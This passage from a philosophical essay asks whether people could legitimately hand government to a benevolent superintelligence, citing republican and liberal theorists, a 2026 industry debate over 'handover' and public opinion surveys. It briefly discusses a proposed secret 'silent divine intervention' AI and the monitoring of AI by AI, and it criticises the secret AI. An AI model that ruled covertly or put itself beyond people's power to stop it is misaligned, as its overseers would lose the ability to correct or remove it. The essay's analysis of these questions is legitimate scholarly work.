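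But a benevolent superintelligence would have no moods to watch, and people would gain nothing by flattering it. They might fear it at first, but by assumption they would be mistaken. Most of the burdens that make having a master bad for everybody would be absent. Pettit could reply that dependence on another's will is a low status even when it brings no such burdens. That may be true, but a patient who feels no humiliation can reasonably ask why her status should matter more than her cure, and it is hard to answer her without a view about which lives have dignity.

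The argument may also apply too widely. Thomas Simpson points out in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) that a large enough group of citizens could always band together and overpower any individual. If the mere ability to interfere made someone a master, everyone's neighbours would already be their masters. But the neighbours would have to organise, agree and overcome resistance, whereas a superintelligence in charge of the police could act at once. Domination presumably comes in degrees, and the superintelligence's would be extreme.

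### A machine that cannot act against people's wishes

The builders might try to remove the superintelligence's power to interfere at will by making it unable to act against people's considered wishes, meaning what people would want if they had all the facts and thought carefully. Suppose a town votes to keep its old bridge. The machine works out that the residents would want it gone if they understood how badly it had rusted, and takes it down overnight. A year later, nearly all of them agree that the machine was right.

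Pettit has defined domination in two ways, which lead to different conclusions about this town. In *Republicanism*, whoever interferes with people dominates them unless forced to track their interests and ideas. The machine's design forces it to do roughly that, so by this definition the town is free. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), interference dominates people unless they control it. Pettit imagines giving a friend the key to his drinks cupboard and telling him to return it only at a day's notice. If the friend refuses him a drink tonight, Pettit is frustrated but still free, because he set the terms and can end them tomorrow. The residents set no terms and could not have saved the bridge by asking again, so by this second definition the machine dominated them.

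The later definition is better because, under the earlier one, a woman would count as free even if a guardian who could read her considered wishes perfectly ran her entire life. The later definition also suggests how to build a machine that does not dominate anyone. The machine would have to stop whenever the town voted to stop it, perhaps after a month's delay.

Pettit adds that people's control must not depend on the ruler's willingness to accept it. A superintelligence stronger than any army would obey the vote only because its makers had built it to, so the town would need to be sure that neither the machine nor its makers could end that obedience. The residents would also have to understand enough to use their vote. Pettit would give little weight to the kind of control held by Aguirre's chief executive, who just clicks "yes, go ahead".

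Eliezer Yudkowsky and Yoshua Bengio disagree about a machine of this kind in *The 2,000-year-old debate that reveals AI’s biggest problem*. Sigal Samuel asked Yudkowsky whether a machine that followed humanity's coherent extrapolated volition should decide questions like whether to drop a bomb. He was "broadly okay with it" if 80 per cent of humanity would be 80 per cent coherent about what they would want if they knew what the machine knows. That could leave 1.6 billion of the world's eight billion people outside the agreement. Samuel worries about a tyranny of the majority that nobody could escape by moving. Yudkowsky could partly address this worry by building in rights that no majority could override, as constitutions do.

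He also suggested that the machine might do best as a "silent divine intervention", so that nobody would have to choose whether to listen to a voice that knows better. The motive is considerate, because people would go on making their own decisions. But they could not withdraw a power they did not know about, so a secret guardian, however kind, would be almost the opposite of the arrangement in Pettit's drinks cupboard example.

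Bengio rejected the scheme. "I'm not willing to let go of that sovereignty," he told Samuel. Yudkowsky can answer Bengio's other point, that human values come partly from emotion, because his machine would consult people's own feelings. But he has no similar answer to the claim about sovereignty. Even if a bank could predict exactly how a customer will vote, it may not cast her ballot for her. If it did, she could object even if she found elections tedious, so her objection does not depend on choosing being valuable. Bengio, who called sovereignty "my human free will," might want to add that choosing is valuable, but he would then also be making a claim about the good life.

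### Place and the two moral powers

A neutralist who worries about superintelligence cannot simply assert that autonomy is good. *Can Political Liberals Have a Coherent Position on AI and Work?* (Place, 2025) discusses the same problem in the workplace. Critics say software that assigns and monitors tasks takes away workers' autonomy, dominates them and alienates them from their work. Place thinks a neutral state cannot act on these complaints as they stand, because they rely on disputed ideas about how people should live. One study he discusses describes delivery couriers' feeling of autonomy as an illusion. But one of the couriers, who admitted the job was dull from a technical point of view, liked the traffic, the changing city and the people he met. The state would need a theory of autonomy that he does not share to overrule him.

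Place keeps the concerns but restates them in terms of what Rawls called the two moral powers. The first is the capacity to pursue and revise a conception of the good, and the second is a sense of justice, the capacity to understand, apply and act from fair terms of cooperation. Whatever people believe, they need the first to live by their beliefs and to change them if they come to think they are wrong, and the second to live fairly among people who believe something else. So the state can protect both powers without ranking the ways of life people use them to pursue.

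The same method works for superintelligence. The complaint that a machine would leave people nothing to decide becomes a complaint that they would lose the ability to revise their plans. A man whose machine has chosen his jobs, homes and hobbies since he was eighteen may not be able to say at forty what else he could want. Alienation matters if people feel so disconnected from everything they do that they stop thinking their plans are worth pursuing. Government by machine would leave citizens no occasion to apply their sense of justice to their laws.

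Restated in this way, the complaints about personal life justify much less than a ban. Schools could make children practise difficult choices, and a benevolent machine could leave people to choose their own hobbies. Place's own remedies for the workplace are a guaranteed minimum income or its equivalent, a say for workers, and support for people who want to own property together. Place also insists that people may make trade-offs, such as taking dull work because it is well paid. Giving up useful work in return for a cure is a similar trade, and a ban would forbid it.

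The complaint about laws looks stronger, but it is difficult to press given the distinction Rawls draws in *Political Liberalism* between two reasons for taking part in politics. Classical republicans say that citizens must take part because otherwise the powerful will take their liberties away. Civic humanists say that political activity is the best kind of life, or a large part of it. Rawls accepts the first view and rejects the second as a contested conception of the good. A benevolent superintelligence would protect people's liberties whether or not they voted, so the classical republican's reason would no longer apply. Someone who still wanted people to govern because governing makes excellent use of their sense of justice would be a civic humanist.

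Rawls thought that citizens cannot validly give up their basic liberties, including the vote, even by voluntary agreement, which would rule out a permanent handover. But he gave those liberties priority largely because people need them to exercise their moral powers, and people would still use their sense of justice in families, clubs and workplaces. Another defence of the vote is that it shows everyone's equal standing. Women without the vote could see that the law ranked them below men. Under a machine government nobody would have a vote, so lacking one would not rank anyone below a neighbour.

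### People who do not value autonomy

Some religious and traditional people do not want to direct their own lives. A Benedictine monk vows to obey his abbot. A young woman may want her parents to choose her husband because that is how her family has always done it. If parliament banned superintelligence on the ground that everyone should be the author of their own life, as Raz's account of autonomy might suggest, it would be taking sides against both. Rawls avoided this by asking citizens to accept only political autonomy, which means sharing in lawmaking as free and equal citizens, and leaving them to decide how much to obey anyone else.

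The monk can keep his vow and still vote. Although he doesn't care about independence, he can also object if the abbot of another monastery starts giving him orders, because he never promised to obey that abbot. Collective self-rule can appeal to devout people in the same way. In *Scoop*, an Axios article, Mills (2026) quotes Maryland governor Wes Moore, who cited Genesis to argue that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". A neutral state could not use Moore's reason, but it can count him among the people who accept the conclusion.

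It is harder to satisfy someone who believes, as Plato did, that self-government is a mistake and that the wise should rule. A ban on machine government imposes a burden he never wanted. He may give up his own share of power by never voting, or by always voting as a machine advises, but he would need a further reason to give up his neighbours' shares for them. Under the neutral defence of self-rule, he need not admire it, but he must explain why his preference should settle who governs everyone else.

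### Good results and the right to rule

His best explanation would be that everyone would be better governed. Joseph Raz's theory of authority comes close to accepting that explanation. Raz thought a ruler normally has authority over people if they would follow the reasons that already apply to them better by obeying it than by relying on their own judgement, as a patient does better by taking the dose on the label than by guessing. A superintelligence might pass this test more easily than any government in history. But Raz excluded matters in which it is more important to decide for oneself than to decide correctly. If a supporter of self-rule says that government is such a matter because deciding is part of a good life, the argument is perfectionist again.

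David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that being an expert does not in itself entitle someone to be the boss. A doctor may know that her neighbour ought to stop drinking, but that does not entitle her to lock up his wine. Manuel Quezon made a similar point about the Philippines when it was an American colony, saying he would prefer a government run like hell by Filipinos to one run like heaven by Americans.

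Part of Quezon's complaint would not apply to a benevolent machine. Colonial governments ranked one people above another and usually served their own interests. But even if the United States had governed the Philippines perfectly and without contempt, Filipinos could still have questioned its right to govern them.

Estlund gives a reason for this that does not rely on the value of self-government. He thinks nobody may rule others on the basis of a claim they could reasonably reject, and people can always reasonably dispute who the political experts are. Superintelligence weakens this argument, since its knowledge would be much easier to demonstrate than any human elite's. Doctors could test its cures, and engineers could test its bridges. But no test can establish how much liberty to give up for equality, or how much the living should sacrifice for people not yet born. Citizens who disagreed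 about such things would also disagree about what a benevolent ruler would do, and those who thought the machine had got the balance wrong would have no way to correct it.

This is a better basis for a neutral ban on machine government than Pettit's or Rawls's, because it applies even to a ruler who is kind, competent and careful of people's liberties. However, existing states did not get everyone's permission either. David Hume compared a poor man who stays in his country to someone carried aboard a ship while asleep, who can leave only by jumping into the sea. A democrat has to concede this, but citizens of a democracy do have an equal share in changing the laws and replacing their leaders, and permanently handing government to a machine would take that away.

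### Voting for a handover

If authority comes from the people, perhaps they can vote to give it to a machine. A parliament can already let a central bank set interest rates, and nobody thinks it has stopped governing, because it can change the law next year. It could let a superintelligence set them on the same terms. Estlund's objection would not apply, since citizens who disliked the results could take the power back.

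A vote for a permanent handover is different, even if a large majority supports it. In December 1851, French voters approved Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte's seizure of power by more than seven million votes to about 640,000. He had arrested leading opponents first, so the vote was hardly fair. But a fair vote would not have made the decision easier to reverse. He became emperor a year later, and the French removed him only after his defeat in war in 1870.

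The children of those voters had no say. Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued in *The Social Contract* (1762) that even if a man could give himself away, he could not give away his children. In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson used mortality tables to calculate that most of the adults alive at any time would be dead in about nineteen years, and concluded that every constitution and law should expire after that long. People live longer now, but if two per cent of voters died each year and young people replaced them, most of those who had approved a handover would be dead within 35 years.

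Madison replied that later generations benefit from much of what earlier ones do, and that laws which kept expiring would make life insecure. He was surely right about ordinary laws, and a benevolent superintelligence might leave descendants better off than any constitution has. But descendants can repeal a constitution they dislike. Even a clause that nobody may amend can leave them in charge, as Germany's Basic Law does by protecting the principle of democracy from amendment. Permanently handing power to a superintelligence would bind them to a ruler they could not remove, and their prosperity would not show that they had agreed to it.

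So a people may delegate power to a machine but may not surrender it permanently. In practice the two could be hard to tell apart, because a country that no longer had the staff to run its own institutions could not use its legal right to switch the machine off.

### The handover debate of autumn 2026

These questions came up outside philosophy in late 2026, after people in the AI industry began to say openly that machines might end up in charge. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reported a lecture at Harvard on 22 October by Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures. Ball argued against what he called the industry's "silent consensus" that AI will take control of companies and governments. He said that people in the industry expect this because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good.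 He rejected "the forfeiture of human primacy" and pointed out that AI had caused much less unemployment than believers in the consensus would once have predicted from its abilities. He admitted that he could be wrong, and that if autonomous AI companies began to beat human competitors, many basic tenets of liberalism might have to be abandoned.

In early November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that humans must never cede control to superintelligence. He opposed a future in which people only perform tasks that AI systems decide to reward. O'Shei (2026), in *Human control over AI is more than an engineering problem*, called this position incoherent because it assumes that people can build superintelligence and stay in control. O'Shei added that developers who refuse to use AI tools already lose jobs and promotions to colleagues who do.

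The essayist Scott Alexander defended deliberately handing control to AI in *Against Against Handover*. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists his five versions as Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. In the last, people build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned with human values, and ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit. Alexander wrote that he would rather let such an AI choose its own direction, and humanity's, than have people choose for it.

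Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist, brought the idea to a wider audience on 11 November in *Handing over humanity* (2026). She described an employee of a large AI company who expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule people permanently. He did not prefer this outcome, but he saw no alternative once superintelligence existed, and he feared extinction more. Teslo also discussed Alexander's essay and *AI 2040*, a proposal by prominent members of the AI safety community that she considered the most concrete account of a handover to AI. She could not see what democracy would mean after a handover, or when most of humanity would consent to one. She also found no satisfying account of how people would remain useful to one another.

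Ball published his lecture on OpenAI's website on 18 November as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), noting that the views were his own. Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a New York Times conference the same month, where he appeared with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

On 25 November Axios reported that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, thought humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases should. Mills connected this view with earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February Amodei had said that "life-critical, safety-critical cases" should go to AI, though he has also said that people will want to stay in charge of many things even if they make worse decisions. In a 2024 essay he had described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think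 makes sense to reward in humans. The report also mentioned an old company slide about a "utopia ruled by god in a box". An Anthropic spokesperson said that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes him as saying that people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination "at the altar of efficiency or security". Amodei opposed government by AI but thought it clearly desirable in many cases for AI to do tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he compared the issue to old arguments about autocracy, in which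 speed does not justify giving up self-determination. He accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without making different products. Axios stood by its report.

Commentators disagreed about whether to believe Amodei. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found that the denial matched his other public statements and doubted that the slide had gone through full corporate approval. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, inferred that Amodei supports a handover, based on his own writing and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

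On 30 November Altman and Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*. OpenAI gave "humanity's control over its own future" as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit its capabilities.

Several of these authors mixed claims about good lives with claims about who has the right to decide.

| Author | Claims about the good life | Claims about authority |
|---|---|---|
| Ball | People can use AI to expand their own abilities | Humans should not give up the direction of their institutions |
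| Alexander | Leaves humanity's direction to the AI | People may hand over power once they are satisfied that the AI is aligned |
| Teslo | People need to be useful to one another | Most of humanity has not consented, and democracy might lose its meaning |
| Amodei | Automating some tasks would save many lives | Legitimacy and self-determination come before efficiency and security |
| OpenAI | AI should empower people as much as possible | Humanity should control its own future |

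Altman had appealed more openly to the good life a few months earlier. In a June post with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, he rejected automating everything as "unfulfilling" as well as dangerous, according to The Executive Brief's *Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki warn*. The writer Jack Despain Zhou's reaction to the debate also belongs with the perfectionists. *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou 2026) describes a friend who had never attempted a computer-assisted run through the video game Pokémon Blue, but set a world record for one after a couple of days of prompting Claude. The friend probably achieved very little by Bradford's conditions, but nobody ruled him without his consent.

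Alexander's view depends on authority more than it may seem. He wants people to satisfy themselves about the machine before they hand over power, so in effect he asks for their authorisation, but only once. Teslo's question about consent is therefore the right one to ask him, and so is Rousseau's question about the children.

Amodei's principle is the clearest claim about authority in the debate, because it would apply even if the machine governed better. His distinction between governing and completing tasks fits this principle. It makes sense for people to drive less once self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, as supporters of a handover argue, but the passenger still chooses where to go. The distinction is harder to apply to the economy his 2024 essay describes. Deciding who gets what is one of the main things governments do, so machines that distributed a country's income would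 be governing it unless people had chosen the rules and could change them.

### From a ban on handover to a ban on superintelligence

The arguments about authority concern machines that govern. A supporter of self-rule who wants to ban a superintelligence that only designs drugs has to show that people could not keep it out of government once they had built it.

Mowshowitz comes close to claiming this. He knows of only one plan that avoids a handover without being at least as bad: not building superintelligent AI. He thinks the alternatives are either worse or too unstable to last. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon explains the instability by saying that organisations, whatever their original goals, tend to end up hastening the machines' arrival and giving them more of themselves, because that has been the best way to succeed. The computer scientist Boaz Barak still hopes to keep people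 in control by using AI to monitor other AI. But his plan would need a cap on the rate of progress, and Mowshowitz reports that Barak does not know a good way to set one.

Barak's difficulty comes partly from AI being misaligned, and that part doesn't apply to a benevolent superintelligence. Such a machine might decline to govern, but it would still steer the country if officials always followed its advice. A ban based on self-rule depends on the prediction that they would, which is plausible but untested.

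OpenAI proposes something between a ban and permission. Its two principles are that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. It suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The education writer Stephen Downes commented that this is a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

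If the machine were benevolent, the demand for safeguards would be easy to meet, but the limit on how far its abilities may exceed people's would still have a purpose. Voters can supervise an adviser who is somewhat cleverer than they are, as they do with central bankers, by comparing its advice with that of others and looking at the results. If they could not follow its reasoning at all, they would have to take its advice on trust or ignore it. A limit on the gap might therefore protect self-rule while sacrificing less than a ban would, because people would still get whatever cures a less capable machine could find. Perplexity seems a poor measure of this gap, since a model could predict text much better than people without having any influence over their laws. If AI companies set the limits among themselves, citizens could challenge the companies' authority as they would the machine's.

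A patient who needs a cure that only a superintelligence could find may not care who governs. She can give up her own vote but not her neighbours', and they have a right to refuse to be governed by a machine. But that right does not include a right to keep medicine from her. They would be justified in withholding it only if she could not have it without the machine ending up in control of them, and they would first have to look for a way to prevent that.

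Relying on self-rule creates another difficulty for supporters of a permanent ban, because a people with the right to decide its future may decide to build a superintelligence, provided that it keeps the power to stop. If parliament refused after a fair and well-informed vote in favour, it would be replacing the people's judgement with its own, which is what it had objected to in superintelligence.

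## What people say they want from benevolent AI

No country has held a vote on whether to build a superintelligence, so surveys are the best evidence of what people would choose. Most ask about today's chatbots or a future AI that may be dangerous. Far fewer ask whether people would want a machine that was safe and acted for their good.

### Trusting a chatbot and wanting it to govern

The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, runs Global Dialogues, a series of online surveys of public views on AI. In each round, about a thousand people from around 70 countries answer questions and vote on one another's written answers. In 2025, about 37 per cent of respondents agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives.

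The question was only about what AI could do, so the answers don't necessarily show support for government by AI. A woman may think her accountant would make better decisions than her member of parliament without wanting the accountant to govern her. AI was also being compared with politicians, whom many people rate very poorly.

Journalists more often quote another of the project's figures, 58 per cent, but accounts differ on what it measures. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* reports that 58 per cent of people trust AI chatbots more than elected representatives. Its *Democracy and AI*, a review of the same year, reports that 58 per cent agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than local elected representatives. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that in the fourth round, in May 2025, 58 per cent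 of about 1,050 participants trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, and 28 per cent trusted elected officials to do so.

The third version is almost certainly right, because it matches the question in the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, which was how far people trust AI chatbots to act in their best interests. The second version cannot be right if about 37 per cent gave that answer all year. The first seems to come from comparing two separate answers, which does not show how many people trust chatbots more than officials. The share who trusted only their chatbot could be anywhere from 30 per cent, if everyone who trusted officials also trusted their chatbot, to 58 per cent, if nobody trusted both.

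People can also trust a chatbot and still want to keep it under control. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that in the sixth round, in August 2025, about eight in ten preferred an AI that asked permission before it handled money, suggested medical actions or organised family logistics, even if that made it slower. The most direct support for a handover is that 28 per cent thought an AI system should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome. But that figure comes from the same review as the mistaken 58 per cent, so it needs some caution.

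Similar results appeared before chatbots were common. In January 2019 IE University in Spain polled 2,500 adults in seven European countries. A quarter would have preferred AI to politicians, though reports differ on the role they wanted it to have. The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* says in one sentence that the AI would make policy decisions and in another that it would guide them. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) quotes a version in which it makes "important decisions about the running of their country". The difference matters because a government can still refuse a machine's advice.

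The same paper mentions a 2024 study in which more than 60 per cent of respondents would approve of giving AI a quarter of the weight in political decisions and politicians the rest. Under that arrangement, politicians who agreed with one another could always outvote the AI. AI candidates have done badly in real elections, and Japan's "AI Mayor" received only 516 votes in 2022. But novelty candidates usually lose, so we can infer little from these results about how people would vote if the AI were really capable.

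### When people assume the machine is more accurate

In its ninth round, published in 2026, the Global Dialogues project asked 1,103 people in 69 countries how they would most like their community's decisions to be handled. The most popular answer, chosen by 49.7 per cent, was an AI that helped them understand the issues while they decided. Only 3.7 per cent wanted an AI to decide for them, and 8.4 per cent wanted another person to do so, which suggests that people mainly object to losing the decision, whether to an AI or to another person.

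The project then asked people to suppose that AI decides more accurately than humans. Even so, 65.8 per cent said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6 per cent said it should never set a criminal sentence. Of all the questions in these surveys, this one comes closest to the philosophers' assumption of a benevolent superintelligence.

One of the most popular explanations was that "we humans are the ones affected, we are the ones who make the decision". At least 45 per cent of every demographic group agreed with it. This explanation is about who has the right to decide, and it would make sense even to someone who found politics dull and didn't want a life of effort. These results therefore support the argument from self-rule much more than the argument from striving.

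People were more relaxed about letting a machine apply existing rules. A third would rather have an AI do this quickly than sit through a longer meeting in person. CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media* (2026) adds that almost 40 per cent expected an AI to weigh their interests more fairly in a decision about daily life, while about 31 per cent expected a person to do so. Dario Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks seems to match what many people think.

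But an accurate machine may not be benevolent. Respondents can accept that a machine is accurate and still worry that its owners will change it later. They may also take "accurate" to mean right about facts, which leaves open whether the machine would weigh values as they do. Or they may accept the assumption for the survey without believing it. Some of the 65.8 per cent, though no one can tell how many, were probably still expressing fear.

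The project recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 67 per cent of them were under 35. The project describes the exercise as a structured dialogue, not a representative opinion poll. Younger people are less worried about AI than older people, at least in the United States, so a sample with more older people might well have been even less willing to let a machine rule.

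### American polls on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute commissioned the firm Bryson Gillette to poll 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks (Bryson Gillette, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). This is nearly the usual definition of superintelligence. They also read that supporters expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks.

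According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64 per cent of these respondents thought superhuman AI should be developed only once it was proven safe and controllable, or never. That includes 30 per cent who said never. Only 5 per cent wanted it as quickly as possible.

The 30 per cent could have chosen to wait for proof of safety but did not, so they are the best available estimate of how many Americans would oppose even a safe superintelligence. The estimate is rough. Some of them probably think superintelligence could never be proven safe, and would not object if it really were safe. But some of the 34 per cent who chose to wait might decide they disliked life with a safe superintelligence. That option also required the AI to be controllable, which a benevolent AI might not be.

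Respondents were less opposed to "expert-level AI", which would match skilled human experts across many tasks. Seventeen per cent wanted it never developed, 13 points fewer than for superhuman AI. The difference could come from people who mind being surpassed, or from people who think a cleverer machine is more dangerous.

The pollsters also asked which considerations were good reasons to develop superhuman AI and which were good reasons not to.

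| Reason to develop | Called it a good reason | Reason not to develop | Called it a good reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving all major scientific challenges | 67% | Potential extinction of humanity | 66% |
| Creating abundance and eliminating scarcity | 66% | AI becoming impossible to control | 66% |
| Competing with other countries | 59% | Replacing human decision-making | 65% |
| Ending disease, ageing and death | 58% | Concentration of power in its creators | 65% |
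| Enabling space exploration and colonisation | 56% | Improving beyond human intervention | 64% |
| Expanding human capabilities and consciousness | 53% | Transformation of human society and values | 61% |

Levels of agreement with the poll's six reasons against superhuman AI fall within five points of one another, probably because respondents who disliked superhuman AI agreed with whatever counted against it. It is hard to believe that people consider a change in social values nearly as bad as everyone's death, so the poll is weak evidence that Americans object to losing decisions almost as strongly as they object to extinction. People who knew more about current AI separated the items a little more, with 79 per cent agreeing on extinction and 75 per cent on the loss of decision-making. None of the twelve items mentions achievement, effort or being needed, so the poll did not test the perfectionist's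 main worry.

Eighty-three per cent of respondents considered curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI. Only 58 per cent considered ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 22 per cent considered it a bad one. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a person can want a cure for cancer without wanting to live for ever. Still, many Americans might prefer to find cures with weaker AI tools, as Yuval Noah Harari recommends.

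In December 2023 YouGov found that 60 per cent of 2,082 adults in Great Britain were uncomfortable with an AI more intelligent than the average human, and 26 per cent were comfortable. An AI could fit that description and still fall far short of superintelligence, and the question did not cover people's reasons for being uncomfortable.

Polls from 2026 suggest that much of the opposition depends on safety and on what alternative is offered. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely American voters on 10 and 11 June. Offered no regulation or a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, 63 per cent chose the ban and 17 per cent chose no regulation. Offered a ban or mandatory safety standards, 21 per cent chose the ban and 66 per cent chose the standards. Quoting only one of these results could make a ban seem to have either wide support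 or little.

In the same survey, 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it, and 86 per cent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Respondents might want the off switch for safety, because they fear an attack, or for freedom, which on Philip Pettit's account requires the power to stop even a benevolent machine. The survey does not show how far either reason explains the result, and it did not offer a permanent ban as an option.

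Other polls measure how people feel about AI in general. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 American adults in February and March 2026, 17 per cent expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade and 42 per cent expected a negative one. Gallup reports that Americans' attitudes towards AI became more negative in 2026 after improving for two years, especially among young adults.

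### The question hardly anyone asks

The physicist Max Tegmark's *Superintelligence survey* (2017), which accompanied his book *Life 3.0*, came closer to asking what people want from benevolent AI. It asked whether they wanted superintelligence, who should control it, and which of twelve futures they preferred. Some of these futures describe a benevolent AI. In one, an AI runs society by strict rules that most people think are good. In another, an AI looks after people but hides well enough for them to feel in charge of their lives. Since both AIs are benevolent, someone who prefers the second future is presumably not choosing it out of fear of being killed.

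The 14,866 respondents chose to answer a survey about superintelligence on a website devoted to the subject, so they are not typical of the public. A large sample does not correct this bias. In 1936 the American magazine *Literary Digest* collected more than two million replies to a postal poll and predicted the wrong winner of the presidential election. In Tegmark's list of futures, a permanent human ban on superintelligence research also comes with an Orwellian surveillance state, so a person who wanted a ban in an ordinary democracy could not choose one.

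A better survey would tell all respondents to assume that the superintelligence was safe, then vary what it did. Half could read about one that only did research, and half about one that also made the laws. Within each half, some would learn that a vote could switch it off at any time, and others that nothing could. Suppose 25 per cent opposed the one that only did research, 30 per cent opposed the lawmaking one that people could switch off, and 65 per cent opposed the lawmaking one that they could not. Most of the opposition would then concern permanent loss of control. If 60 per cent opposed even the one that only did research, and said it was because they wanted people to make the discoveries, many people would share the perfectionist's objection.

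The survey should also ask about tradeoffs, because otherwise respondents can favor striving without considering what they would give up for it. For example, it could ask people who want human discovery to continue whether they would still want that if a cure their own child needed came ten years later.

Even in this survey, some respondents might not believe the assumption that the machine is safe. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of opinion research, warns that attitudes to AI have many sides and that the concept itself keeps shifting. Researchers could ask respondents afterwards how likely they had thought the machine was to do harm, and look separately at those who had imagined it safe.

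### What a majority could justify

Suppose such a survey found that 70 per cent of a country wanted a permanent ban on benevolent superintelligence because they thought an easy life was a poor one. The result would show that the idea was popular but contested. It would not show that the disagreement was reasonable in John Rawls's sense, which requires it to survive careful thought in good faith. A two-minute online answer is weak evidence that it would. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) similarly criticizes new AI tools that draft statements of a group's shared view, because few of them give participants much chance to reflect.

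Support from 70 per cent would not make the reason neutral either. A law based on scripture would still be a religious law if nine-tenths of the country belonged to that church. Popularity would help under the more modest perfectionism that Mang defends, which lets the state act on judgments about the good life that nearly everyone accepts. But 70 per cent does not amount to nearly everyone. The only figure above that comes close is the 86 per cent support for an off switch, which is a view about control rather than the good life.

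Parliament could instead defend a ban by saying that it was simply giving people what they want. Ronald Dworkin's *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) distinguishes personal preferences, about what a person will have or do, from external preferences, about what other people should have or do. Some voters might expect their own lives to go on much as before but think everybody else ought to work. Their support could turn a minority for a ban into a majority, much as the steerers do when they side with the strivers. Dworkin objected to counting such preferences because it gave one side's way of life extra weight when outsiders approved of it.

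The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that each of these voters still counts only once, and that ignoring their wish leaves out something they care about. Hart has a point about the counting, but a person who wants a stranger to go without medicine so that the stranger will lead a more strenuous life has a weaker claim than the stranger, even if a poll counts them equally.

Opinion matters more directly to the argument from self-rule than to the argument that life under a machine government would be worse. The complaint about self-rule is that people have not authorised such a government, and 65.8 per cent saying "never" is evidence that they do not want to. A survey can't establish whether life would be worse, only how many people think so.

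If a poll found a majority in favour of a handover to AI, that would not bind the rest. Even a fair referendum could not authorise a permanent handover, and a poll has less authority than a referendum. Participants in a global survey do not share a government, so even a large majority of them could not decide for the others.

Governments should pay attention to these numbers for practical reasons too. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) argue in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* that public opinion affects whether AI oversight is feasible and seen as legitimate. They surveyed 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025 and asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above". An authority that nobody trusts will meet resistance, however well designed it is. But being seen as legitimate is not enough, since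 people have also regarded kings as legitimate. Gallup found that opinion can turn within a year, so it is a better basis for a law that parliament has to renew than for a permanent one.

### Preferences that adapt to circumstances

A perfectionist may not be troubled by any of this, because what people want depends on what they are used to. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster called a preference adaptive if it shifts, without the person noticing, to fit what is available, as when the fox in the fable cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to very poor women who say they are satisfied with little food or schooling because they have never had reason to expect more. A government that went by their stated satisfaction would do nothing to improve their situation.

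The perfectionist can say the same about people who grow up with a superintelligence. They may be content to do nothing difficult because they never need to, but they could still have lost something.

Some of today's enthusiasm for AI may already be adaptive, meaning that people have adjusted what they want to what they think they can get. In the ninth round of Global Dialogues, 48.7 per cent said that one of the main things stopping them from having a say in community decisions was that their view would not change anything. The philosopher Jeff Sebo, quoted in CleanTechnica, points out that chatbots are always available and patient, while politicians often seem distant and self-interested. A woman whose council has ignored her for twenty years may decide that she never cared about having a say and would be happy with a benevolent AI, but she might change her mind if the council started answering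 her letters.

The wish to keep striving could also be an adaptive preference. Nearly everyone has always had to work, and hating every hour of it would be miserable, so people have a strong motive to find meaning in it. They may also have convinced themselves that leisure is undesirable because they couldn't have it.

In 2006, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test to check for this kind of bias. Under the test, people who think it would be bad to have less of something should say whether it would be good to have more and, if not, why the present amount is about right. Few people who want to protect human striving would abolish antibiotics to give doctors harder problems. They can answer that a superintelligence, unlike earlier labour-saving inventions, might leave people very little else useful to do. But this answer relies on a claim about how much useful difficulty a life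 needs, and people's attachment to the present amount does not support that claim.

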